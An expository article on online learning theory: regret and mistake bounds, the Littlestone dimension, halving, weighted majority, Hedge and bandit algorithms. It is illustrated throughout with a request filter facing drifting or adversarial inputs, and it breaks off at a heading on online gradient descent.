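# Online learning and regret bounds: guarantees that hold for any sequence of data

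## What can be guaranteed about a learner when nothing is assumed about the data?

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies programs that learn while they predict. "Online" means that the data arrive in sequence, one item at a time, and has nothing to do with the internet. The program, called the learner, makes a prediction for each item, then receives the right answer and may change its method before the next item arrives. Theorists study how badly a learner can do in the worst case, over every possible sequence of data.

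Most of machine learning theory starts from a friendlier assumption: the data are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., meaning that every data point comes separately from one fixed distribution. Nobody knows the distribution, but it never changes, and that buys a great deal. Suppose an engineer has a finite list F of candidate rules and picks whichever made the fewest errors on T past examples. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of the chosen rule on fresh data exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most

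$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2|F|/\delta)}{T}}.$$

With a thousand rules, ten thousand examples and δ at 1%, this comes to about 5 percentage points. The proof uses the fact that an average of many independent draws rarely strays far from its mean, so each rule's error rate on the examples is very likely to be close to its true error rate. Adding up the small chances of failure extends this to all thousand rules at once, so the rule with the lowest error rate on the examples is very likely to be almost as good as the best rule. The proof depends on the i.i.d. assumption, because a rule only has a "true error rate" if past and future examples share a distribution.

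Suppose a filter labels each request to a public service as safe or unsafe, and a reviewer then supplies the correct label. The requests drift as users and their habits change. They also respond to the filter, since what it blocks today affects what people send tomorrow; Foster and Rakhlin remark that data which depend on a learner's own past decisions do not look i.i.d. Some senders are opponents who reword an unsafe request until one version gets through, then send that version again. *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2011) uses email spam as its example of a sequence that adapts to the learner in this way. Instead of trying to model each of these effects, online learning theory assumes nothing about where the sequence comes from.

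### The protocol

The filter works in rounds, numbered t = 1 to T, where T is the horizon. Each round has four steps:

1. The filter receives a request, xₜ.
2. It outputs a prediction, pₜ: 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe.
3. The correct label, yₜ, arrives.
4. The filter incurs a loss ℓ(pₜ, yₜ), here 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and may revise its rule.

Each request first tests the filter and then trains it, so there is no separate training phase. As Orabona (2019) points out in *Online Learning*, "overfitting" has no meaning in this setting, and nobody can tune the learner on held-out data, because there is only one stream, which the learner sees only once.

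Theorists call the source of the requests and labels the "adversary", or sometimes "Nature". The word "adversary" is a way to talk about the worst case. If a bound holds against an opponent with unlimited computing power who wants the filter to fail, it also holds for ordinary users with shifting habits.

### Why there is no cap on errors

Without further assumptions, nothing limits the filter's total number of errors. Suppose the filter is deterministic, so that the same history and request always produce the same prediction. An adversary who knows the program can work out each prediction beforehand and give the opposite label as the correct one. The filter then makes T errors in T rounds, even if every request is the same.

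Even an adversary that knows nothing about the filter can do almost as much damage. Suppose each label is decided by a fair coin flip. Past flips don't help predict the next one, so every prediction is wrong with probability one half, and the expected number of errors is T/2 whatever the filter does. Since T/2 is the average over all possible label sequences, the filter's expected number of errors must be at least T/2 on some sequence. Random guessing already achieves T/2 on every sequence. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, conclude that a naive worst-case analysis is "fruitless", since no method can beat guessing in the worst case.

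So a useful guarantee must either restrict the labels or measure success against something other than zero errors.

### Realizable labels and regret

The realizable case restricts the labels by assuming that some rule in a fixed class H labels every request in the sequence correctly. The adversary still chooses the requests and need not choose the perfect rule in advance, but it can contradict the filter only while at least one rule in H agrees with every label so far. For suitable classes, the total number of errors stays below a fixed number, called a mistake bound, however long the sequence runs. A property of the class called its Littlestone dimension determines how small this bound can be.

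Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, notes that bounds of this kind do not predict when the errors will occur. An adversary can repeat one familiar request for any length of time before sending new ones, so a filter that makes no errors in its first year may still make all of them later.

For a real filter the realizable assumption is usually false anyway. Reviewers disagree, some requests are ambiguous, and no rule on the list is perfect. The agnostic case drops the assumption altogether and compares the learner with the rules in H on the same sequence. Each rule then serves as a comparator, H is the comparator class, and the regret is

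$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(p_t,y_t)\;-\;\min_{h\in H}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(h(x_t),y_t).$$

The first sum is the learner's total loss. The second is the total loss of the single best rule, which nobody can identify until the sequence is over. If the filter makes 340 errors on ten thousand requests and the best rule on the list would have made 300, the regret is 40.

The usual goal is sublinear regret, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round goes to zero. Textbooks call such a learner "no-regret", which is a little misleading because its total regret may grow for ever.

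When the learner is compared with a set of experts, coin flips no longer rule out a guarantee, because the experts can't predict them either. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues observe that, as long as there aren't too many experts, most sequences look random to the learner and to every expert, so the learner can easily keep up with the best one. The difficult sequences have some structure that one expert exploits, and the learner has to identify that expert quickly.

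### Why the learner must randomise

Switching from errors to regret is still not enough. Suppose H contains only two rules, "always safe" and "always unsafe". Against any deterministic filter, the adversary can again choose the opposite of each prediction and force T errors. The rule that always gives the more frequent label errs at most T/2 times, so the filter's regret is at least T/2, which is linear in T. Shalev-Shwartz credits this impossibility result to the information theorist Thomas Cover.

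A filter can be wrong in every round even without a malicious opponent. Foster and Rakhlin run a filter that follows whichever rule has done best so far, a strategy that works well on i.i.d. data. The two rules are "always safe" and "always unsafe", ties go to "always safe", and the labels alternate, starting with unsafe. In odd rounds the rules are tied, so the filter predicts safe, but the label is unsafe. In even rounds "always unsafe" is one ahead, so the filter predicts unsafe, but the label is safe.

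To counter the adversary, the filter can choose a probability pₜ of answering "unsafe" and then draw its answer at random, while the adversary must fix the label yₜ before the draw. The adversary may know the program, the probability and all earlier draws, but not the current one. The expected loss in a round is then |pₜ − yₜ|.

On the alternating sequence, a filter that keeps pₜ at one half makes T/2 errors in expectation, the same as the better constant rule, so its regret is zero. For a constant rule to make fewer errors than the filter, the adversary must favour one label, and the filter can then gradually shift its probability towards the rule that predicts that label. A deterministic filter can only switch outright from one answer to the other, which the adversary exploits.

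For any finite class, Shalev-Shwartz shows that some randomised learner keeps its expected regret on every sequence below

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T\ln|H|}.$$

With the two constant rules and ten thousand requests, that is about 59 errors more than the better rule, whereas a deterministic filter could make 5,000 more. With a thousand rules, it is about 186. An algorithm called Hedge, which gives each rule a weight that shrinks with its past loss, achieves bounds of this type. Foster and Rakhlin note that for finite classes the average regret shrinks at the same rate as the i.i.d. guarantee, up to constants, even with no assumptions about the source of the data.

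The learner needs randomness only because its answer has to be yes or no. In Orabona's opening example, the learner instead guesses a number between 0 and 1 and pays the squared distance to the adversary's number. Guessing the average of all past numbers, without randomness, gives regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T, even if the adversary picks its number after seeing the guess. This is the same follow-the-best-so-far strategy that failed on alternating labels. It works here because the best guess in hindsight moves by only about 1/t in round t, and the loss changes smoothly with the guess. Shalev-Shwartz treats randomisation as a way of giving yes-or-no problems this smoother, convex form. A filter that must either admit or block a request has no halfway answer, so it needs the random draw, and the draw must stay secret. If an attacker can predict the filter's random numbers, the filter is effectively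 deterministic against that attacker, and the linear lower bound applies again.

### Adversaries that react

An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance, perhaps with full knowledge of the learner's program, while an adaptive adversary chooses each item in response to the learner's past actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, formalize this distinction by writing the loss in each round as a function of all the learner's actions up to and including that round. The adversary is oblivious if the loss depends only on the current action. For example, users whose habits change regardless of the filter are oblivious, while people who probe it for gaps are adaptive.

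The regret bound for the randomised learner holds against both kinds of adversary, but its meaning changes when the adversary is adaptive. The second sum in the formula scores each comparator on the requests that came, and an adaptive adversary chose those requests in response to this particular filter. Had "always unsafe" been running from the start, the attackers might have sent something else or given up. Arora and colleagues give the extreme example of a learner that finds an action after which the adversary assigns every action the maximum loss, and then keeps repeating that action. Its regret stops growing because all its comparators now lose just as much, but such an algorithm "is merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". They propose policy regret instead, which compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have suffered had it followed the comparator all along.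 This is a far more sensible measure for a filter under attack, but it is much harder to keep low. They prove that no learner can keep policy regret sublinear against every adaptive adversary with unlimited memory.

### What "for every sequence" leaves in place

A regret bound requires no assumptions about where the data come from, but it does depend on the designer's choices, starting with the class of rules. If the best rule on the list mislabels 30% of requests, a filter with zero regret also mislabels 30%. A longer list may include a more accurate rule to compare the filter with, and for finite lists it increases the bound only modestly, because the bound grows with the square root of ln|H|.

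The choice of loss is also an assumption. In the bounds above, the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for blocking a harmless request as for admitting an attack. Orabona says the problem is hopeless without some restriction on the losses, and defends such restrictions by arguing that designers usually have a say in the losses but almost never in the future. This argument is fair for a scoring rule but less convincing when the loss represents harm, since a designer can cap the loss in the formula without limiting the damage an admitted attack does.

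The protocol also assumes that the filter receives the correct label in every round, whatever it predicted. In a foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi describes settings with less feedback. The learner may find out only whether it was right, or it may get feedback on only some of its predictions, as when a spam filter's users report only on the mail that reaches their inbox. A request filter without a reviewer is in much the same position as that spam filter, because nobody tells it that a request it blocked was harmless. The bounds above do not cover that case, and the achievable regret depends on what feedback remains.

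These ideas are older than machine learning. Orabona traces the word "regret" to John Milnor in 1951, in connection with work by the statistician Leonard Savage, who disliked the word as too "charged with emotion". In 1957 the statistician James Hannan gave a randomised strategy for repeated games whose average regret tends to zero. The same result follows from a theorem about games with several payoffs at once, which David Blackwell had published in 1956. In 1965 Cover studied the prediction of arbitrary binary sequences and showed that, with two reference forecasters, the smallest achievable worst-case regret grows like the square root of T. Many computer scientists took up the subject in the late 1980s. Littlestone's 1988 paper covered the realizable case, where the learner can hope to make only a finite number of errors in total.

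## When can a learner stop making mistakes after a fixed number?

Suppose the filter's designers have a list of 1,024 rules and know that one of them labels every request correctly, but don't know which one. They can then guarantee that the filter makes at most 10 mistakes, however long it runs and whoever chooses the requests. Littlestone proves this with the halving algorithm, versions of which go back at least to 1972.

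The filter keeps a list of the rules that match every label so far. It answers each new request with the majority vote of the listed rules, then deletes the rules that were wrong when the correct label arrives. If the filter errs, at least half of the listed rules were wrong, so the list shrinks by at least half. The filter never deletes the perfect rule, so after ten errors a list of 1,024 rules contains only that rule, and the filter makes no more errors. In general, with N rules the filter makes at most log₂ N errors, and it needs no randomness, unlike in the agnostic case.

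The filter often makes far fewer than log₂ N mistakes. Suppose each of the 1,024 rules marks a different type of request as unsafe and all other types as safe. Most rules label any request safe, so the filter answers "safe" until the one unsafe type arrives, and that mistake identifies the correct rule. With infinitely many such rules, log₂ N gives no bound, but the filter would still make at most one mistake.

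### Mistake trees

The exact number depends on how long the adversary can keep contradicting the learner while some rule in H still fits every label given so far. A mistake tree is a plan for doing so. Each node holds a request and has two branches below it, one for each label. The class H *shatters* a tree of depth d if every path from top to bottom has d requests and, for each of the 2ᵈ paths, some rule in H gives the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension of H is the largest d for which H shatters such a tree, or infinity if there is no largest. Each path needs a different rule, so the dimension is at most log₂|H|.

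Littlestone's theorem states that this dimension is exactly the smallest number of errors that a deterministic learner can guarantee in the realizable case.

To force d errors, the adversary sends the request at the top of the tree, waits for the prediction, gives the opposite label and moves down the branch for that label. After d rounds the learner has made d errors, and some rule in H still agrees with every label. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz point out in *Agnostic Online Learning* (2009) that a learner that randomises its predictions still expects at least d/2 errors, because an adversary that follows a random path makes every prediction wrong with probability one half.

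A learner called the Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more than d mistakes. Like halving, it keeps a set V of surviving rules. For each request x, it splits V into the rules that answer 0 and the rules that answer 1, and predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. Suppose V has dimension k. The two groups can't both have dimension k, because placing their two trees under a new node holding x would give a tree of depth k + 1 that V shatters. So the group with the smaller dimension has at most k − 1. The learner keeps this group after a mistake, so each mistake lowers the dimension of V by at least one. At dimension zero only one rule is left, and the learner makes no more mistakes.

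Halving can predict poorly because it compares the sizes of the two groups, and a large group may be easier to learn than a small one. Littlestone gives an example with nine rules and eight possible inputs, where an adversary can force three errors from halving but only two from the Standard Optimal Algorithm.

### Thresholds: easy with i.i.d. data, hopeless against an adversary

For i.i.d. data, the corresponding quantity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the rules in H produce every possible combination of labels. A class is learnable from i.i.d. data exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension but can be much smaller.

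Suppose each request has a risk score between 0 and 1, and each rule marks a request as unsafe if its score is at or above some threshold. The VC dimension is 1, because no threshold makes the lower of two scores unsafe and the higher one safe. The filter can use any threshold between the highest score labelled safe so far and the lowest labelled unsafe. If the requests are i.i.d., the probability that it errs on the next request after seeing t requests is at most 2/(t + 1). This is because only the closest score on each side of the true threshold could cause an error if it came last, and each of the t + 1 scores is equally likely to come last. The expected number of errors over the first ten thousand requests is therefore less than 19.

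An adversary can make the same filter err every time. It first sends a score of 0.5. If the filter answers "unsafe", the adversary gives the label "safe", so the true threshold lies above 0.5, and then sends 0.75. If the filter answers "safe", the adversary gives the label "unsafe" and then sends 0.25. The adversary keeps halving the interval, which always still contains possible thresholds. After T rounds the filter has made T errors, although some threshold fits every label. The class of thresholds shatters trees of every depth, so its Littlestone dimension is infinite.

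This attack needs ever more precise scores, so it fails for a smoothed adversary, which cannot concentrate its inputs too finely. It also fails on a finite grid of scores. With 1,023 possible scores there are 1,024 distinguishable thresholds, and the adversary can force only 10 errors. Doubling the grid adds one error. A score stored in 64 bits takes at most 2⁶⁴ values, so the filter errs at most 64 times.

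For a single score, the infinite dimension comes from treating the score as a real number, and on a computer the cap on mistakes is modest. The cap is larger with many features. For rules that set a lower and an upper limit on every feature, the best possible cap grows in proportion to the number of features times the logarithm of the number of values each can take, according to a result cited in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026). With thousands of finely measured features, even an optimal filter of this kind could make many thousands of errors.

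Daga and Ramu themselves find the exact dimension for a single interval, where a rule marks as unsafe every score between two limits, or none at all. For a grid of m ≥ 3 scores it is

$$\max\left(2\left\lfloor\log_2\tfrac{4(m+1)}{7}\right\rfloor,\;2\left\lfloor\log_2\tfrac{2(m+1)}{5}\right\rfloor+1\right).$$

For 1,023 scores this gives 18, slightly less than the 20 expected from two separate binary searches. The obvious learner answers "safe" until an unsafe score appears, then searches for each limit in turn. For about half of the grid sizes below 100,000, an adversary can force one more error from it than from the optimal learner, but never two more. On random sequences, however, the optimal learner makes more errors on average than the obvious one, so the learner with the best worst-case guarantee isn't always the best choice for ordinary data.

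They also consider rules that mark as many as j separate intervals. On a grid of at most 2j scores, every labelling is possible, so the adversary can force an error on each score. On somewhat larger grids, it can force one more error for every two scores added. Beyond that, doubling the grid adds 2j errors, one for each endpoint. The proof checker Lean has verified these formulas.

### When the learner knows the requests in advance

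A filter sometimes has to label a stored batch of requests, so it can read the whole batch before its first prediction, though it still receives the labels one at a time. Theorists call this the transductive setting. It helps greatly with thresholds, because T known scores allow only T + 1 different labellings, so halving errs at most log₂(T + 1) times. For ten thousand requests, that is at most 13 errors, even if the scores are real numbers.

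*A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023) explains that the same argument works for any class of finite VC dimension v and gives at most on the order of v log T errors. *Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2024) gives the example of halfspaces, rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a cutoff. An adversary can force a number of errors proportional to T when it reveals the inputs one by one, but only proportional to log T when the learner has them all beforehand.

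*Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* (Chase, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) settled a 30-year-old question about how much advance knowledge can help when the Littlestone dimension d is finite. For every class, the adversary can still force on the order of √d mistakes, and for some classes it can force no more than that. The best earlier lower bound was of order log d.

Chase and colleagues' lower bound starts from 2ᵈ rules, one for each path of a mistake tree. An adversary that forces an error whenever it can may lose the chance to force more later. For example, if only one surviving rule contradicts the prediction, forcing an error leaves only that rule, and no further errors can be forced. Their adversary therefore forces an error only if each label would keep at least a fraction 2^(−c√d) of the surviving rules, for some constant c. Otherwise it gives the label that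 most of them give. They construct a list of requests that always leaves a single rule under this strategy, but is short enough that the rounds without a forced error remove few rules. Each forced error divides the number of rules by at most 2^(c√d), so getting from 2ᵈ rules to one takes on the order of √d errors.

Fixing the list of requests in advance helps the learner only if the learner sees the whole list before it starts. If the adversary reveals the requests one at a time, it can still force d errors from any deterministic learner, because it can simulate the learner while choosing the list.

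### Learners that must choose a rule from the class

The Standard Optimal Algorithm may give a pattern of answers that matches no rule in H. For example, when each rule marks exactly one type of request as unsafe, the best learner starts by answering "safe" to everything, which no rule in H does. A *proper* learner must announce a rule from H before each request arrives. Designers may need a proper learner if H lists the only actions available, or if people must be able to understand the rule in use.

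A deterministic proper learner can err in every round even when the Littlestone dimension is 1. In each round, the adversary sends the type that the learner's rule marks as unsafe and labels it "safe". This works if there are more types than rounds.

A proper learner can do much better by choosing its rule at random. Chase and Mehalel (2026) prove in *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* that such a learner can keep its expected errors to order d log T, improving on the previous best bound of order d log⁶ T. Their learner looks for a probability distribution over the surviving rules such that, on every request, a rule drawn from it agrees with the Standard Optimal Algorithm with high probability. If no such distribution exists, the surviving rules split into fairly few groups of lower dimension, and the learner uses Hedge to combine learners for each group. At most d successive splits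 are possible.

The factor log T is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose there are n = T/log T types and the adversary labels everything "safe". A learner that picks uniformly among all n rules errs with probability 1/n in each round, or about log T times in total. If it discards each rule that has been wrong, its error probability rises from 1/n to 1/(n − 1) and so on, and its expected errors still total order log T. Chase and Mehalel show that no strategy improves on this by more than a constant factor. A proper learner's expected number of errors therefore has no fixed cap for some infinite classes of finite dimension.

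### What an optimal bound costs to compute

These bounds don't account for computing time. In each round, Halving has to evaluate every surviving rule, and the Standard Optimal Algorithm has to compare two Littlestone dimensions, which are hard to compute in general even when the whole class is written out.

Some useful classes have fast algorithms that come close to the optimum. Suppose a request is unsafe exactly when it contains at least one of k banned words, out of a vocabulary of n. Littlestone's algorithm Winnow gives every word a weight of 1 and answers "unsafe" if the weights of the words in the request add up to more than n/2. After a false alarm it sets the weights of those words to zero, and after a miss it doubles them. False alarms never contain banned words, so banned words never lose their weight. Winnow makes at most 2k log₂ n + 2 mistakes. For five banned words among 10,000,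 the bound is 134. Halving would make at most 59 mistakes, but it would have to track about 8 × 10¹⁷ rules, while Winnow stores 10,000 weights.

Not every class allows such a compromise. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) construct a class of Littlestone dimension 1 in which each rule encodes the solution to a logic puzzle. The rule answers 0 on almost every input, but if the input names the puzzle and a position i, it answers with the i-th bit of the encoded solution. A slow learner can answer 0 until its first error, identify the puzzle from that input, solve it by exhaustive search and never err again. A fast learner can memorise each input labelled 1, but it makes one error on each, for a total proportional to n, the length of the solution.

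A fast, nearly optimal learner that needed only about log n labels would make the puzzles quick to solve, because a program could try every combination of those labels, run the learner on each and check whether a solution came out. Blanc and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time learner can keep its errors to order log n unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which few computer scientists believe. Their class is artificial, so the result rules out a fast general method but does not show which practical classes are hard.

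In another approach, which is closer to how engineers train models, the learner can access the class only through a program that finds the rule with the fewest errors on given data. According to *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025), such learners can achieve a finite mistake bound, but it is exponential in the Littlestone dimension.

### The link to privacy

Finite Littlestone dimension also determines which classes a program can learn privately from i.i.d. data. Differential privacy requires that changing one training example changes the distribution of the program's output only slightly. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) proves that privately learning a class of dimension d takes at least of order log* d examples, where log* d is the number of times one must take the logarithm of d to bring it below 1. This bound grows extremely slowly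 but without limit, so classes of infinite dimension, such as thresholds on a continuous scale, are not privately learnable. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) proves the converse, that every class of finite dimension is privately learnable in the standard approximate sense, using a number of examples doubly exponential in d. Moran and Yan (2026), in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*, reduce this number to order d log d, which is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible bound in terms of d alone. Lyu (2025), in *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited*, gives a learner that is private while working online and makes roughly d^9.5 log T errors against an oblivious adversary.

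### When no rule is perfect

All these caps on errors belong to the realizable case, but a fixed cap can survive outside it if the reviewers' slips are random. Suppose one rule in a finite class is always right, but each label that reaches the filter is wrong with probability at most γ < 1/2, independently of the others. Ben-David and colleagues count errors against the right answers, and not against the noisy labels. They show that some learner's expected total never exceeds

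$$\frac{\ln|H|}{1-2\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

With 1,024 rules and a quarter of the labels wrong, this is about 52 errors, however long the filter runs. The filter ends up far more accurate than its reviewers. This depends on the reviewers' errors being independent. If they always mislabel the same kind of request, the filter has no way to distinguish their mistake from the truth. For infinite classes, the bound has d ln T in place of ln|H|, and for some of these classes the number of errors must grow with log T.

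If the labels can be anything, the regret bound from the previous section still covers finite classes, but it grows with ln|H|, so it gives no guarantee for infinite ones. Ben-David and colleagues solve this by replacing the class with a finite set of experts, one for each choice of at most d rounds. Each expert runs the Standard Optimal Algorithm, reverses the prediction in the chosen rounds, and updates as if its own answers were correct.

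For every rule h in H, one of these experts gives the same answers as h on the whole sequence. If h supplied the labels, the Standard Optimal Algorithm would err in at most d rounds, and the expert that reverses exactly those rounds reproduces h. There are at most about Tᵈ experts, so the bound for finite classes gives an expected regret of at most about

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,d\,T\ln T}.$$

For an infinite class of dimension 1 and ten thousand requests, this bound allows about 215 more errors than the best rule makes. The result proves that low regret is possible, but the method is hardly practical, since the learner would need more than 10³³ experts for a class of dimension 10.

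The adversary can force nearly this much regret. It splits the T rounds into d blocks and repeats one request throughout each block, choosing each round's label by a coin flip. The requests follow a path down a mistake tree, taking at each node the branch for the label that came up more often in that block. Any learner errs in half the rounds on average. Some rule in H gives the more frequent label in every block, so it makes at least √(dT/8) fewer errors than the learner on average. For the 1,024 thresholds on a grid and ten thousand requests, the best achievable regret is therefore between about 112 and 186.

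Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, removed the factor ln T from the regret bound by studying random samples. Suppose an auditor uses a random sample of requests to estimate how common various kinds are, while an adversary sees which requests are sampled and chooses the next ones accordingly. If the collection of kinds has Littlestone dimension d, a sample of order d/ε² is enough to estimate all their frequencies to within ε with high probability, however long the stream. If the dimension is infinite, no fixed sample size is enough. The same analysis shows that the optimal regret is of order √(dT). A class therefore allows sublinear regret exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. Thresholds on a continuous scale have infinite dimension, so an adversary can force linear regret on every learner.

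## How can a learner do nearly as well as the best of many experts?

Halving deletes a rule at its first error, so if no rule on the list is perfect, it eventually deletes them all. Weighted majority, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1989, only reduces a rule's influence after an error. Researchers call the rules "experts" here because the method works for anything that predicts in every round, such as a fixed rule, a human reviewer or another learning program.

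Each of the N experts starts with a weight of 1. The filter gives the answer with more weight behind it, then halves the weight of every expert that was wrong. When the filter errs, experts with at least half of the total weight were wrong, so the total falls by at least a quarter. After M errors the total is at most N(3/4)ᴹ. An expert that has made m errors still has weight (1/2)ᵐ, and the total can't be smaller than that. Putting the two together gives

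$$M\;\le\;\frac{m+\log_2 N}{\log_2(4/3)}\;\approx\;2.41\,(m+\log_2 N).$$

If the best of 1,000 experts makes 300 errors, the filter makes at most about 747. A smaller penalty than halving brings the factor 2.41 closer to 2, but the two constant rules from the first section show that no deterministic filter can get below 2 on every sequence.

### Hedge

Hedge gets rid of this factor by following one expert at random instead of taking a vote. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits the algorithm to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, and it also goes by the names "exponential weights" and "randomized weighted majority", as *Online Learning with Many Experts* (2017) notes. Let Lₜ₋₁(i) be the total loss of expert i before round t, where the loss in each round can be any number from 0 to 1. Hedge follows expert i with probability

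$$p_t(i)=\frac{e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(j)}}.$$

After each round, Hedge multiplies each expert's weight, including those of experts it did not follow, by e^(−η × loss), where the loss is that expert's loss in the round. The learning rate η > 0 sets how strongly losses affect the weights.

Suppose there are three experts, A, B and C, and η = ln 2, so that each error halves an expert's weight.

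| Round | Weights of A, B, C | Probabilities | Who errs | Hedge's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | C | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | B and C | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | A | 0.57 |

Hedge makes about 1.5 errors on average over the three rounds, while A and B make one each, so its regret is about 0.5. The total weight falls from 3 to 2.5, then to 1.75 and 1.25. In round 2, Hedge had a 60% chance of following an expert that erred, and the total weight fell by 30%. The total weight falls more in rounds where Hedge's expected loss is larger. But it can never fall below the weight of the best expert, which limits how much Hedge can lose.

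The proof makes this exact. Let Wₜ be the total weight after round t, so W₀ = N. Let ℓₜ(i) be the loss of expert i in round t, and let ℓ̂ₜ be Hedge's expected loss, the average of the ℓₜ(i) weighted by their probabilities. Then

$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(i)}\;\le\;e^{-\eta\hat\ell_t+\eta^2/8}.$$

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, and it follows from the derivatives of the logarithm of the sum as a function of η. At η = 0, the logarithm is 0 and its slope is −ℓ̂ₜ. Its second derivative is the variance of the experts' losses under a reweighted distribution, which is at most 1/4 because the losses lie between 0 and 1. The logarithm therefore lies at most η²/8 above the line −ηℓ̂ₜ.

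Multiplying these ratios over all T rounds bounds the final weight from above in terms of Hedge's total expected loss, L̂. The best expert, with total loss L*, bounds it from below:

$$e^{-\eta L^*}\;\le\;W_T\;\le\;N\,e^{-\eta\hat L+\eta^2T/8}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

$$\hat L-L^*\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is large if Hedge reacts too slowly to find the best expert, and the second is large if it reacts too strongly to each loss. They balance at η = √(8 ln N / T), where the bound becomes

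$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,T\ln N}.$$

This is the bound from the first section, and its proof does not depend on where the losses come from. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 186, or less than 2% per round. The right learning rate is then about 0.074, so an error reduces an expert's weight by only 7%. With a million experts, the bound rises only to 263.

This choice of η requires knowing the horizon in advance. A learner who doesn't know it can restart Hedge with a new η whenever the number of rounds doubles. It is better to shrink η steadily, using 2√(ln N / t) in round t. According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), shrinking η this way increases the bound by a factor of only √2 whatever the horizon, compared with about 3.4 for restarting.

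A designer who trusts some experts more than others can also start with unequal weights. If expert i starts with a share π(i) of the weight, the same proof gives ln(1/π(i)) in place of ln N in the regret bound against that expert. Suppose one of the 1,000 experts gets half of the weight and the other 999 share the rest equally. With the same η as before, the bound falls from 186 to 102 against the favoured expert and rises only to 195 against each of the others, so the guarantee is only slightly weaker if the favoured expert turns out to be the wrong choice.

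### Why no learner can do better

To see that Hedge's bound is close to the best possible, suppose that in every round an adversary flips a separate coin for the correct label and for each expert's prediction. Every learner then makes T/2 errors on average, and so does each expert. But regret compares the learner with the expert that turned out best, and among many experts some will make fewer than T/2 errors by chance.

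The number of errors an expert makes has a standard deviation of √T/2. The luckiest of N experts typically beats the average by about √(2 ln N) standard deviations, or √(½ T ln N) errors. This matches Hedge's upper bound, including the constant, in the limit of many rounds and many experts. For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the luckiest expert makes about 162 fewer errors than average, so every learner has an expected regret of at least about 162 on some sequence, compared with Hedge's upper bound of 186.

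The learner in this example does nothing wrong, since no expert has any skill. Regret can therefore be positive even when no better strategy was available beforehand.

### When the learner sees only its own loss

Hedge needs every expert's loss as input. The request filter can compute these losses because the correct label shows which rules were right. Many other learners receive only the result of the action they took. For example, a service may show each user one of ten safety warnings and record only how the user responds to that one. Theorists call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because playing one machine doesn't show what the others would have paid.

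The Exp3 algorithm deals with this by running Hedge on estimated losses. If it takes an action that had probability p and suffers loss ℓ, it records a loss of ℓ/p for that action and 0 for the others. Suppose a warning has probability 0.1 and would cause a loss of 0.5. Exp3 records a loss of 5 for it one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so the estimate averages 0.5, the true loss.

These estimates can be much larger than 1, so Hoeffding's lemma no longer gives η²/8. The proof instead uses the inequality e⁻ˣ ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, which brings in the square of each estimate. For an action with probability p, the expected square is at most p × (1/p)² = 1/p. The proof weights this by p, so each action contributes at most 1, and the N actions contribute at most N per round. The regret is then at most ln N / η + ηNT/2, and the best choice of η gives

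$$\sqrt{2\,TN\ln N}.$$

For ten warnings and 10,000 users, this bound is about 679. If the service could see how each user would have responded to all ten warnings, Hedge would guarantee regret of at most 107. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, the Exp3 bound is larger than 10,000, so it guarantees nothing. The bound on average regret per round falls below 2% after about 35 million rounds.

Most of this regret is unavoidable. Suppose every loss is a fair coin flip, except that one action's expected loss is lower by an amount of order √(N/T). A learner can try each action only about T/N times on average, which is too few to detect such a small difference, so it picks the wrong action most of the time and its regret is of order √(NT). *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* explains that another algorithm, Tsallis-INF, achieves this rate, so Exp3 is only a factor of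 about √(ln N) from the best possible.

The regret bound grows with the number of actions, but adding experts raises it only slightly. Suppose 1,000 experts each recommend one of the ten warnings. A variant called Exp4 sees only the response to the warning it chooses, and uses that response to estimate the losses of all the experts who recommended that warning. With K actions, N experts and T rounds, its regret is at most √(2KT ln N), or about 1,175 over 10,000 rounds in this example.

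Exp3 and Exp4 find out about an action only by taking it, which is no help if a single trial can do irreversible harm.

### Online gradient descent

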